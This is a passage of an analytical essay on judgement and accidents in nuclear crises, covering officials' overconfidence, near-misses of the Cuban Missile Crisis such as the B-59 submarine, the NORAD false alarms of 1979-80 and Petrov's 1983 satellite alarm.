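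Friedman scored each answer by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the truth, which counts as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. This is called a Brier score, and lower is better. Someone who answers 50 per cent every time gets 0.25. Someone who says 90 per cent about statements that are true 57 per cent of the time averages 0.57 × 0.1² + 0.43 × 0.9², or about 0.35. The average official scored 0.280, and 68 per cent of officials did worse than 0.25, so most would have done better by answering 50 per cent to every question. The officials did know something, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge.

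The officials also leaned towards false positives, or believing things that aren't true. To check that the wording did not cause this, Friedman asked some officials how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others the reverse. The two average answers should add up to 100 per cent, but over 280 questions of this kind they added up to 110. A warning crew that asks only whether a signal is an attack may therefore arrive at a higher probability than one that also asks how likely a fault or a research rocket is. The survey does not show how much higher, because an error of a few percentage points on an ordinary question reveals little about how officials would treat a chance of one in 100,000.

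Some of the overconfidence was easy to remove. Friedman had a randomly chosen group of officials spend about two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence before they began the survey. They scored 0.274 on average, against 0.291 for a group that had not done the reading. Lower scores are better, and the difference was a quarter of a standard deviation. About nine-tenths of the gain came from lower certainty, so the reading made officials more cautious without teaching them anything about the world. Both scores were still worse than 0.25. Because each official took only one survey, it is not known whether the effect would last even a week, or until a crisis.

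Most experiments on judgement use students or members of the public, and scholars disagree about how far officials share these groups' biases. Friedman could compare officials with the public because 775 people on a crowdsourcing website had taken the same survey as one class at the US National War College. He also had figures from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast world events.

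| Stated probability | True for officials | True for the online public | True for Good Judgment volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

The volunteers answered different questions, so their better figures may not mean better judgement. The comparison with the online public is fairer, and it suggests that a career in national security does little to reduce overconfidence. Findings about overconfidence in the public therefore probably apply to officials too. The comparison doesn't show whether the same is true of findings about other biases, or about the effects of stress, which Friedman did not study.

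Judgements in finished intelligence work can differ considerably from answers to a quick survey. As Friedman recounts, David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian government analysts of the Middle East and found them underconfident, meaning that the analysts were right more often than their stated probabilities implied. Nicholas Miller studied 199 American intelligence judgements about the spread of nuclear weapons and found considerable overconfidence at first, followed by improvement. Friedman suggests that the Canadian analysts' organisation may have overcorrected their natural overconfidence. If so, an organisational routine counteracted personal bias. But such checking takes time, and a president with six minutes to decide will get very little of it.

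### Leaders whom nobody contradicts

Groups do not always help. Friedman notes that people who already think alike can make each other's errors worse. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, argues that this danger is greatest in personalist regimes, where one leader holds power and institutions do little to restrain it. She expects four biases to matter most there:

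- overconfidence
- the planning fallacy, or expecting a project to go faster and more cheaply than similar ones did
- the illusion of validity, or trusting a prediction because the evidence seems to fit together
- the prominence effect, or letting the consideration that seems most important settle a choice regardless of the others.

In McDermott's account, such leaders choose advisers for loyalty, hear few objections and have learned from their rise to power to trust their instincts. They also lack the feedback that makes weather forecasters good at predicting rain, because nobody gets regular practice at handling nuclear crises.

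The measurements support only part of McDermott's argument. They show that overconfidence is widespread, but not that it is worse in autocrats. Friedman surveyed officials, not heads of government, and he says his findings may not hold for states such as China. McDermott's contrast with democracies may also be too sharp for a launch decision, because an American president decides alone too. Democratic institutions have more chance to help beforehand, when the government appoints the president's advisers and prepares the menu of options.

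### From volunteers to missile crews

Experimenters cannot ethically make volunteers feel anything close to the fear a president would feel in a warning conference, so an effect too small to detect in a laboratory might be large in a real crisis. Volunteers can also take their hand out of the ice water if they find it unbearable, as 13 of the 40 stressed participants did in the first experiment by Smeets and colleagues, while a president has no such way out. The volunteers are also unlike most leaders, since Smeets and colleagues accepted nobody over 35 and only 20 to 25 per cent of the people they screened met the health and other criteria. Friedman's participants were much closer to the people who would advise in a crisis, but they answered without fear or serious consequences, and he treats their answers as first intuitions.

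Studies of stress and of overconfidence rarely test trained crews. Long practice might protect crews from stress, or it might make it harder for them to stop the wrong drill, and experiments on volunteers who learned a task an hour earlier can't show which. Nuclear forces could study this in the exercises they already hold, by varying the time allowed, asking crews to assign a probability to each simulated alarm and scoring the answers as Friedman did. His survey, scoring and individual feedback took about twenty minutes per class.

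## The Cuban Missile Crisis archives

The Cuban Missile Crisis is the best-documented nuclear confrontation, and it subjected trained crews, officials and two national leaders to a kind of fear that no laboratory can reproduce. In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba, and an American U-2 spy plane photographed the launch sites on 14 October. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October, calling it a "quarantine" because a blockade counted as a wartime action. On 28 October Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles.

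Kennedy secretly taped many of his meetings, and the US government has since declassified naval logs, cables and military histories. Sagan used such files for *The Limits of Safety*. The Soviet record is much thinner, and for some incidents historians have only what participants recalled decades later.

### A lost spy plane over Siberia

In October 1962 U-2s were flying from Alaska to the North Pole to collect radioactive dust from Soviet nuclear tests. The flights had nothing to do with Cuba. According to the journalist Dobbs (2008), nobody at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran America's bombers, land-based missiles and these U-2s, considered suspending them. The pilots' unit flew more than 90 missions over Cuba that month, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified SAC History Recounts Nuclear and Intelligence Operations during Cuban Missile Crisis*, and the unit's commander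 did not know that one of his planes had left for the pole.

Captain Charles Maultsby took off at 4 a.m. Washington time on 27 October. A compass is useless near the pole, so he steered by the stars until the northern lights hid them. He found his last few position fixes "highly suspect", but he held his course and turned for home at what he mistakenly thought was the pole. At 11.59 a.m., when he should have been landing in Alaska, he crossed the coast of eastern Siberia, more than a thousand miles off course. At least six Soviet fighters took off to shoot him down, but they could climb only to 60,000 feet and he was at 70,000.

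SAC's officers knew where Maultsby was because they were intercepting the messages of Soviet radar stations and could plot both his U-2 and the fighters on a screen in Nebraska. But the interception was a closely guarded secret, and they feared that telling him his position would reveal it. Fred Okimoto, the navigator who had planned the route, worked out roughly where Maultsby was without the secret data. From Alaska, Okimoto could see the sun coming up, and he asked Maultsby by radio whether he could see it too. Maultsby couldn't, so he had to be hundreds of miles to the west. Meanwhile, an unknown voice, presumably Russian, was using Maultsby's call sign and telling him to turn the other way. Maultsby got his bearings when he picked up a local radio station playing balalaika music, and he turned until it was behind him.

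Alaskan commanders sent up two F-102 fighters to protect him. Earlier that week technicians had replaced the fighters' conventional missiles with nuclear ones, which was standard procedure at a heightened alert. The procedure made sense against a fleet of Soviet bombers, which one such missile could destroy, but it left a pilot meeting a few Soviet fighters over the Bering Strait with only a nuclear weapon. One of the two pilots, Lieutenant Leon Schmutz, was not long out of flight school. Only the president could authorise him to fire, but he was alone in the cockpit and could physically do it by pressing a few buttons, with no equivalent of the two-person rule that protects missile silos.

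Dobbs reports no encounter between the American and Soviet fighters. Maultsby shut down his engine with about 12 minutes of fuel left, glided for most of an hour and landed on an ice strip at 2.25 p.m. Pentagon records published by the National Security Archive (2008) show that the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, heard about the flight only at 1.41 p.m., after the plane had left Soviet airspace. He phoned Kennedy four minutes later. When he then discovered that SAC had let another U-2 take off for the pole on the same route, he had it recalled.

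Kennedy said, "There's always some son of a bitch who doesn't get the word." The remark was unfair to Maultsby, because nobody had sent word to stop the flights. Kennedy blamed a person for something caused mostly by a routine, although Maultsby also contributed by continuing to use navigational fixes he distrusted.

The episode also tests Jervis's idea that leaders see a plan where there is only muddle. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy the next day that the intruder could easily have been taken for a nuclear bomber, "which might push us to a fateful step". He evidently saw the danger of misreading the flight, and he didn't treat it as an attack. But his letter is little evidence of what the Soviet officers believed when they had to react to the plane overhead. If the fighters had been able to climb another 10,000 feet, the outcome would have depended on those officers' beliefs.

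### The submarine B-59

Later that day the US Navy forced a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface northeast of Cuba. It was one of four diesel submarines that the Soviet navy had sent towards Cuba on 1 October, each carrying 21 conventional torpedoes and a nuclear one that the Americans didn't know about.

Soviet procedures had already made the submarines easier to detect. Drent (2003), in *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea*, shows that their orders required them to average ten knots, twice the speed at which they could stay hidden. Moscow broadcast to them at midnight Moscow time, four in the afternoon near Cuba, so they had to come up to periscope depth in daylight to listen. At least one of the four submarines asked for a different hour and didn't get it. They were built for cold seas, and in tropical water their batteries overheated and took much longer to charge.

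There was no agreed signal for telling a foreign submarine to surface, so on 23 October McNamara approved one. US ships would drop small practice charges about as powerful as hand grenades. In a recording of Kennedy's advisers discussing the procedure the next morning, McNamara says that the submarines may not be able to interpret the accompanying sonar signal, so the charge itself must serve as the instruction to surface. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, noted that the president seemed most worried during these minutes. The State Department sent the procedure to Moscow, but submarine commanders later said in interviews that they never received it, according to the National Security Archive (2012). Drent, however, accepts a report that Moscow did relay it on 25 October.

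Knowing about the signal might not have helped much. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, Orlov, who led the radio interception team on B-59, compared the explosions to sitting in a metal barrel while someone beat it with a sledgehammer. The batteries were nearly flat, most compartments were at 45 to 50°C, and men were fainting from heat and bad air. After a louder explosion, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, who could not reach Moscow, lost his temper, shouted that war might already have started and ordered an officer to ready the nuclear torpedo. Then he calmed down, talked to the brigade's chief of staff, Vasily Arkhipov, and the deputy political officer, and decided to surface.

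Other witnesses describe a dangerous moment later, when B-59 was on the surface among American destroyers and a plane flew over with blinding lights. The historian Plokhy writes in *The world's narrow escape from nuclear war* that Savitsky mistook the plane's flares for an attack, rushed below and ordered the torpedo prepared. A signals officer's searchlight then got stuck in the hatch. The delay gave Arkhipov, still on the bridge, time to see the Americans signalling an apology, and he called off the order.

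Arkhipov gives a different account in *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, a 1997 talk. He says the lights shocked the captain so much that he physically couldn't give orders, and that once the captain could see again, it was clear the plane was firing past the boat. Arkhipov presents the emergency dive as something that could have happened. The National Security Archive (2022) compares his talk with other submariners' accounts, and Peace News summarises two of these from Plokhy's book *Nuclear Folly*.

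| Witness | Where he was | Before B-59 surfaced | After it surfaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlov, radio interception | On board, below | Savitsky ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready, then relented | His published recollection stops here |
| Arkhipov, brigade chief of staff | With Savitsky on the conning tower | Mentions no order | Savitsky was blinded and gave no order |
| Leonenko, torpedo officer | On board, below | Savitsky ordered the torpedo prepared, then relented | Savitsky ordered it again, and Arkhipov stopped the preparations |
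| Mikhailov, navigator | On board, below | Same as Leonenko | Savitsky ordered a dive and called for the torpedo |
| Ketov, captain of submarine B-4 | On another submarine | Nothing reported | Savitsky ordered a dive and the torpedo, but nobody passed the order on |

The accounts conflict most over how far the second order got. If Ketov was right, the officer in charge of the torpedo never heard the order. In Leonenko's version, the crew had begun to prepare the weapon. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Savitsky ordered the torpedo doors closed again after he learned of the apology. Leonenko was in a better position to know, since Ketov was miles away on his own submarine.

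Arkhipov was the only one of the five on the conning tower, but he had the strongest motive to leave things out. He opened his talk by attacking a newspaper that had revealed the story, which he considered part of a plot to disgrace the Soviet armed forces. He used the word "nuclear" only in connection with the newspaper's headline. So his silence about an order is weak evidence that there was none. Burr and Blanton (2002) report in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given one. But they weren't on board, and they kept the story quiet for decades.

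The sources also disagree on whether anyone shot at the submarine. Arkhipov spoke of more than 300 cannon shells. Drent rejects a similar story about strafing because the planes in it, carrier-based Trackers, carried no machine guns. In Plokhy's version the plane was a land-based Neptune, so Drent's objection doesn't rule it out. An American signaller on the destroyer *Cony* remembered the Neptune dropping devices that gave off blinding flashes. Witnesses on both sides reported the flashes, but only Soviet witnesses reported shellfire.

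In Orlov's account, Savitsky "was able to rein in his wrath" and made the decision himself after consulting the other two officers. The popular story that the three of them voted, and that Arkhipov's single vote saved the world, goes beyond what Orlov said. Sources also disagree about the rules for using the torpedo. The National Security Archive reports oral instructions to use it if an American attack holed the hull, while according to one of the histories that Drent examined, its use required a special order from the defence minister.

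Three men aboard remembered an order to prepare the torpedo, which is probably enough to accept that Savitsky gave one, although they all spoke long afterwards and may have influenced each other. An order to prepare a torpedo also doesn't establish an intention to fire it. On a sister submarine, B-130, the captain ordered his nuclear torpedo prepared too, apparently to impress the political officer, and told his subordinates that he had no intention of using it. The officer guarding the weapon objected that nobody could arm it without permission from headquarters. Orlov himself came to think that an accident with exhausted men and failing machines had been a greater danger than a deliberate launch. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, is more concerned about the captains' decisions, and concludes that poor communications and broken equipment might have led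 them to contemplate nuclear use more than once.

The Americans could misread the submarines as well. During the hunt for B-130, sonar operators on the destroyer *Blandy* at first mistook its decoys for torpedoes, and their captain prepared to return fire. This account comes from a book by a junior officer on the *Blandy*, which Drent values for its details but considers unreliable in places.

### A missile test, a bear and a training tape

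Three smaller incidents took place on American soil. Accounts of such mishaps differ in their details. Where they conflict, the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation uses Sagan's version in its list of mishaps because he gives his original sources.

Vandenberg Air Force Base in California regularly test-fired long-range missiles over the Pacific. When the alert rose to DEFCON 3, crews there began fitting test missiles with nuclear warheads and aiming them at the Soviet Union. According to a passage from Sagan in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010), one Atlas missile was already waiting for a test, and the staff launched it on schedule in the early hours of 26 October. They believed the test was routine, but a Soviet observer who knew about the warheads could have mistaken it for an attack. Nobody in the American chain of command stopped the launch, and the Soviets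 did not react. The Soviet Union had no satellites at the time that could see a missile leave California, so its poor early warning probably protected the Americans.

The night before, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a bear climbing the fence and mistook it for an intruder. Security staff had been told to expect saboteurs ahead of a Soviet strike, according to Daily Kos' *How a Bear Almost Ended the World*, so he shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring error set off the klaxon for a Soviet attack instead. Pilots ran to nuclear-armed interceptors and started their engines. Commanders had told them there would be no drills during the alert, so they had no reason to suspect one. An officer telephoned Duluth, learned there was no attack and drove onto the runway with his lights flashing to stop them, as Sagan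 told Racket's *The Duluth, Minnesota Bear That Could've Started Nuclear War*.

The guard's expectation and the faulty wiring compounded each other. The guard was more ready than usual to suspect sabotage, so he saw a saboteur, and the wiring then turned his report of an intruder into a report of war. The danger was limited because the phone call corrected the error, and because the planes couldn't have attacked the Soviet Union. They were interceptors, built to shoot down bombers over North America.

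On the morning of 28 October, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit the Tampa area in Florida. By Sagan's account, they were running a test tape that simulated such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. The unit that normally told them about passing satellites had been given other work during the crisis, and the neighbouring radars that might have contradicted them were not operating. The North American air defence command waited, and the predicted time of impact passed with no report of an explosion.

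That outcome is reassuring, but officers recognised the false alarm because nothing exploded in Florida. They could wait to see whether anything would because they thought only one missile was coming. They could not have used the same check on a warning of a large attack, because waiting for the first explosion would have meant giving up launch on warning.

### Missile sites in plain view

The Soviet operation in Cuba depended on secrecy until the missiles were ready. Yet the crews who built the missile sites laid them out in the same pattern as at home and left them uncamouflaged, which helped American analysts recognise them. This is hard to explain if one assumes that governments act with a single purpose. Allison explained it with his organisational process model. The crews followed a standard procedure developed inside the Soviet Union, where they had never had to hide from a U-2 at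 close range.

Soviet sources have since added Khrushchev's own misjudgement to this explanation. He apparently expected palm trees to conceal the missiles. According to a review of Plokhy's book in The American Scholar, a Soviet general warned, "There's no place there to hide a chicken, let alone a rocket." Khrushchev went ahead anyway, and the construction crews did nothing to make up for his mistake. But at least one person had noticed the problem, which fits badly with the idea that the organisation could only repeat its routines.

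A rigid routine may even have made this crisis safer. Because the U-2 found the sites before they were all ready, Kennedy had nearly a week to argue with his advisers in private before he had to announce anything.

### What the archives changed in Allison's account

Allison wrote his book before most of the documents were available. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, the book was the dominant account for years. Some of its best stories are now in doubt.

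Allison wrote that Kennedy had ordered the Navy to pull its blockade line closer to Cuba, to give Khrushchev more time to think, and that the Navy left it where it was. Historians who later examined the naval records did not find this disobedience. The line was 500 miles from Cuba, and Drent explains that planners based this distance on the range of Soviet bombers on the island. Twelve hours before Kennedy's speech, the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent commanders detailed plans with rules for searches and the use of force, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command, so sailors were not left to run the blockade by habit. The hunt for submarines also followed McNamara's instructions.

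The most quoted scene in this story is a quarrel on the evening of 24 October, when McNamara demanded to know how the Navy would stop a Soviet ship and Admiral George Anderson supposedly told him that it was all in the manual. Anderson later remembered a much milder exchange. By the time of the quarrel, the most important ships had already turned back. Soviet records at the National Security Archive show that the orders for 16 missile-carrying ships to turn back went out early on 23 October. Robert Kennedy's memoir describes the White House waiting on the morning of the 24th for the Navy to meet one of them, the *Kimovsk*, at the blockade line, more than 30 hours after it had been told to turn back.

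Allison also repeated a story that Kennedy had ordered American missiles out of Turkey months before the crisis and was furious that officials had ignored him. In the August 1962 directive that historians later found, Kennedy only asked what could be done to remove them. During the crisis, Khrushchev wanted the missiles removed, and Kennedy traded them away in a secret deal that the public didn't learn of for about 25 years.

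These corrections weaken the version of Allison's model in which organisations defy their leaders, but not the version in which they follow orders and produce results their leaders did not foresee. The Navy did what McNamara told it to do, with charges he had approved, and the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 thought that war had started. Nobody at the White House could have known what the explosions sounded like from inside the submarine.

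### Caution or luck

Historians still disagree about how dangerous the crisis was. *The American Scholar* describes two opposing views. Theodore Voorhees, a lawyer, argues in *The Silent Guns of Two Octobers* that there was never much danger, because both leaders wanted to avoid war and had matters under control. Martin Sherwin, in *Gambling with Armageddon*, credits the avoidance of war to "plain dumb luck", a phrase from one of Kennedy's advisers.

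Much of the evidence supports Voorhees. Khrushchev turned his ships round before the blockade began. Kennedy did not retaliate when a Soviet battery shot down a U-2 over Cuba on 27 October and killed its pilot. At lower levels, the guard on B-130's torpedo invoked the rules, the officer at Volk Field checked before anyone took off, and air defence headquarters held back. Drent attributes the peaceful outcome at sea to prudent captains on both sides, while Burr and Blanton attribute it to cool heads and professionalism, with some luck.

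But leaders can only be cautious about risks they know about. The battery that shot down the U-2 fired without orders from Moscow. McNamara heard about Maultsby when the danger was nearly over, and he learned only in 1992 that nuclear warheads for the missiles had already reached Cuba. Dobbs found that Soviet troops had also moved nuclear cruise missiles to within 15 miles of the American base at Guantanamo without Washington noticing. If Kennedy had ordered an invasion, he would not have known about weapons that were ready to be fired at the invading troops. The leaders' restraint is a good reason to think that a deliberate nuclear war was unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence that an accidental one was unlikely too.

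The underlying disagreement between the two sides is about how likely each incident was to lead to nuclear use. If each of six incidents (the two U-2s, B-59, Vandenberg, Volk Field and Moorestown) had one chance in 100 of doing so, the chance that at least one would was 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6 per cent. At one in 10,000 each, it was 0.06 per cent. No archive contains the right figure, and it surely differed between incidents. A submarine captain calling for his nuclear torpedo seems much more dangerous than a test launch that the other side probably never saw.

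The sum also assumes that the incidents were independent, but several had the same cause. The heightened alert put nuclear missiles on the F-102s, led the pilots at Volk Field to believe the klaxon was real and took the satellite trackers away from Moorestown. The alert measures were all meant to make the country safer or readier. Their role in the incidents is close to what Sagan and Perrow would predict, and is the strongest evidence in the archives against relying on safeguards alone.

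The high-reliability school would expect organisations to learn from such scares, but their record of doing so here is poor. The submarine commanders' draft report of December 1962 left out the incident on B-59, and the commanders later complained that the navy had not studied the voyage systematically. McNamara demanded a full investigation of Maultsby's flight, but the Air Force has never published it, and its official history of his unit calls the mission "100 percent successful".

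## Records of false attack warnings, 1979–1995

The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 are better documented than the scares of 1962. Two senators and the government's auditors investigated them, and Defence Secretary Harold Brown's memos explaining them to President Carter are now public. Accounts of the Soviet alarm of 1983 and the Russian alarm of 1995 rely much more on what people later remembered or chose to say.

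*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate, describes three kinds of telephone conference that could follow a suspected missile attack on the United States. In a missile display conference, duty officers compared what they could see from four command posts: NORAD in Colorado, SAC in Nebraska, the Pentagon's command centre and its alternate in Maryland. If there might be a threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference brought in the president.

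### Test data on live screens

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack, with more than 200 missiles coming from submarines. The attack was a test scenario that had got into the live system. Odom (1979) passed on Brown's explanation to the White House in *NORAD False Alarm*. NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the data were false, so they started the alerting procedure, and the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no missiles. The conference declared the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

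By then the routine precautions had begun. Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces did. Brown's account is probably more accurate. He had a motive to play the event down, but he was writing within two weeks of it to a president who could check his claims.

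NORAD was testing software on its main computer when the simulated attack moved to the live display, and nobody could later reproduce how this happened. Newspapers wrongly reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. Four months later, NORAD's commander still didn't know whether to blame a person, the computer or both. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds. The accident therefore arose from a routine that the staff already considered risky.

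The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". American officials sent a dismissive reply, over the objections of Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy. He thought Moscow had reason to worry, and wrote that false alerts were not rare and that his colleagues' complacency about them disturbed him.

### Twos in place of zeros

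The alarms of 1980 began in a device that sent messages from NORAD to the other three posts. To check that the lines worked, NORAD constantly sent a test message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so the people there could not see the warnings they were sending.

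The fault first appeared on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and nobody took action. It returned at 2.26 a.m. on 3 June. The timeline below combines the Senate report with the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

| Minutes after the first display | What happened on 3 June 1980 |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine missiles, and soon 200 |
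| Under 2 | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200, and its duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| Soon after | The Pentagon's screen shows 220 land-based missiles that have all already landed |
| Before 32 | The duty officer calls a threat assessment conference, and NORAD reports no attack |
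| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

The crews started their engines because the rule required SAC's duty officer to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980) explains that SAC had once kept armed bombers in the air around the clock but now kept them on the ground, so it had to get them ready on any warning, however unlikely. Ending the airborne patrols removed the daily risk of flying nuclear weapons about, but it made the bombers depend on the warning system.

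Officers at all four posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not build up as they would in an attack, and different posts had different numbers. The Pentagon's duty officer called the more serious conference largely so that everybody would hear that there was no threat. But under the procedure, that conference was the signal for the Pacific Command to get its airborne command post ready. Before the plane left the ground, NORAD confirmed that there was no attack, but the plane took off anyway and stayed up for several hours.

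Hart and Goldwater praised the controllers but noticed "an air of confusion" after the controllers had recognised the error. They asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of false data, and whether any set of checklists could cover such a case.

The false warning recurred on 6 June while NORAD, according to the Senate report, was running its system in the same configuration to reproduce the fault. Software that engineers had installed to catch the error failed to do so. SAC's crews ran to their bombers a second time, and their alert lasted 17 minutes. Investigators attributed the fault to a 46-cent chip. In July Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the chip fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark next to the sentence.

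### The man at the other end of the phone

The people in the command posts had doubts almost at once, but the officials they rang had much less information. In his memoirs, Robert Gates, later defence secretary, told a story he had heard from Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then rang back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute away from ringing the president when Odom called a third time and said that other warning systems showed nothing.

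The National Security Archive dates the call to Brzezinski to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. Gates mentioned an exercise tape, which fits 1979, but the hour and the jump in the reported number of missiles fit 1980 better, so Gates may have merged the two alarms. In either case, Brzezinski believed an attack was under way when officers watching the screens already doubted it.

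At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon called Colonel Odom to tell him that a missile was coming from a submarine off Oregon. He found the call "chilling" and wondered what to do with the four or five minutes he had left, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The radar had picked up part of an old rocket falling out of orbit.

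### How often officers met, and how far they went

Marsh (1985) obtained seven years of conference figures from NORAD for *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a thesis at the US Navy's postgraduate school.

| Year | Routine conferences | Conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
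| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Hart and Goldwater covered the 18 months from January 1979 to June 1980, when officers held 3,703 routine conferences, about seven a day, and 147 on possible threats, about two a week. Four alarms went on to a threat assessment conference. Their causes were the test data, the chip, the falling rocket of October 1979 and a Soviet training exercise in March 1980. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that submarine missiles were launched from near the Kuril Islands during the exercise, and that the possible landing points of one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. No alarm had ever led to a missile attack conference.

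*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, lists a fifth threat assessment conference on 6 June 1980. This is probably a mistake, because *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo from that day, records that officers dealt with the alarm at a lower level.

The sixfold rise in possible threats doesn't mean that the system became six times less reliable. Marsh attributed the rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference. The zeros after 1980 are not good evidence of improvement either, because NORAD's commander had changed his practice. He would now probably not call a threat assessment conference unless a sensor site confirmed the warning. Under this practice, the incidents caused by the test data and the chip might never have appeared in the last column.

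The routine count also left out false data from computers and communications equipment, the kind of failure that caused the two worst alarms. It covered events that sensors had actually detected and changes to the sensors themselves. Nobody kept records of the computer and communications failures before June 1980, and NORAD's spokesmen could only estimate that they happened two or three times a year.

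Marsh used the figures to estimate how long the United States could expect to wait for an accidental launch. False alarms had reached the serious stage about once a year. If presidents launched on a warning from only one kind of sensor, they might face a decision to launch every year. If they waited for a second kind to confirm the warning, two unrelated false alarms would have to overlap for at least three minutes of a missile's half-hour flight. The second alarm would therefore have to start within 27 minutes of the first. A year has 525,600 minutes, so at one alarm a year the expected wait is more than 19,000 years.

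The arithmetic is right, but it covers only faults that happen to coincide. A real rocket can trigger warnings from both an infrared satellite and a radar when both are working perfectly. The Soviet missiles of March 1980 were real. A second sensor can confirm that a missile is in flight, but officers still have to judge where it is going and why.

The clean record at the top level is also weak evidence, because Marsh's table covers only seven years, a short time to look for a rare event, and none of those years included a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis. As the earlier false-alarm calculation showed, the same alarm can mean something quite different when an attack is more likely and both sides' forces are moving.

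### Petrov's five missiles

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the satellites' command centre, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He decided in less than five minutes, partly on a guess, according to an interview quoted in Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013).

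The satellite, Cosmos 1382, had registered sunlight reflected from cloud tops as a launch. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* offers a technical explanation that it describes as speculative. The satellite viewed the American missile fields from a very low angle, which Soviet engineers had chosen so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. In unusual conditions, it instead greatly increased the light that reached the sensor. If this is right, a measure meant to prevent false alarms caused this one, as Perrow would have predicted.

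Petrov doubted the warning mainly because it showed only five missiles. He had often heard that an American attack would be massive, and he reasoned that "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles." He also distrusted the satellites, which were new and patchy. Physics Today adds that ground radar showed nothing unusual. That can hardly have influenced him if he decided within five minutes, because the radars would not have detected real missiles until some minutes later. The radar data more likely confirmed his judgement afterwards.

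Petrov's reasoning was sensible and happened to be right, but it would make a poor general rule. The American test data of 1979 showed a massive attack, so an officer who reasoned the same way would have believed the warning. Such an officer would also dismiss a real attack that opened with a few missiles aimed at the leadership. Chatham House suggests that Petrov reached his conclusion by intuition, possibly without realising how ambiguous the data were. Most of what is known about his thinking comes from what he said years later, when he knew the alarm had been false.

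The analyst Pavel Podvig, on his site Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), disputes the popular claim that Petrov "may have saved the world", which appears in NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World*. A warning from Petrov's command centre had to pass through at least three others before a decision, those of the early-warning army, the air defence forces and the General Staff. Podvig is certain that somebody at one of them would have recognised the alarm as false. If nobody had, the General Staff and the political leaders would at most have issued a preliminary command, which prepared the system to carry a launch order. No missiles would have launched until the system detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

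This is a strong objection to the idea that Petrov alone prevented a war, but it is less convincing as proof that there was no danger. Podvig infers what the higher commands would have done from how the system was meant to work, and in the autumn of 1983 Soviet leaders were unusually afraid of an American first strike. Marsh noted that the Soviet defence minister had hinted at launch on warning in 1982 and that the head of the Academy of Sciences had threatened something like it in 1983, though both may have been bluffing. Even a preliminary command would have removed one of the barriers to launching missiles in response to reflected sunlight. Petrov most plausibly prevented a frightening night for the Soviet leadership, with a small and unknown chance of nuclear war.

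### A research rocket and Yeltsin's briefcase

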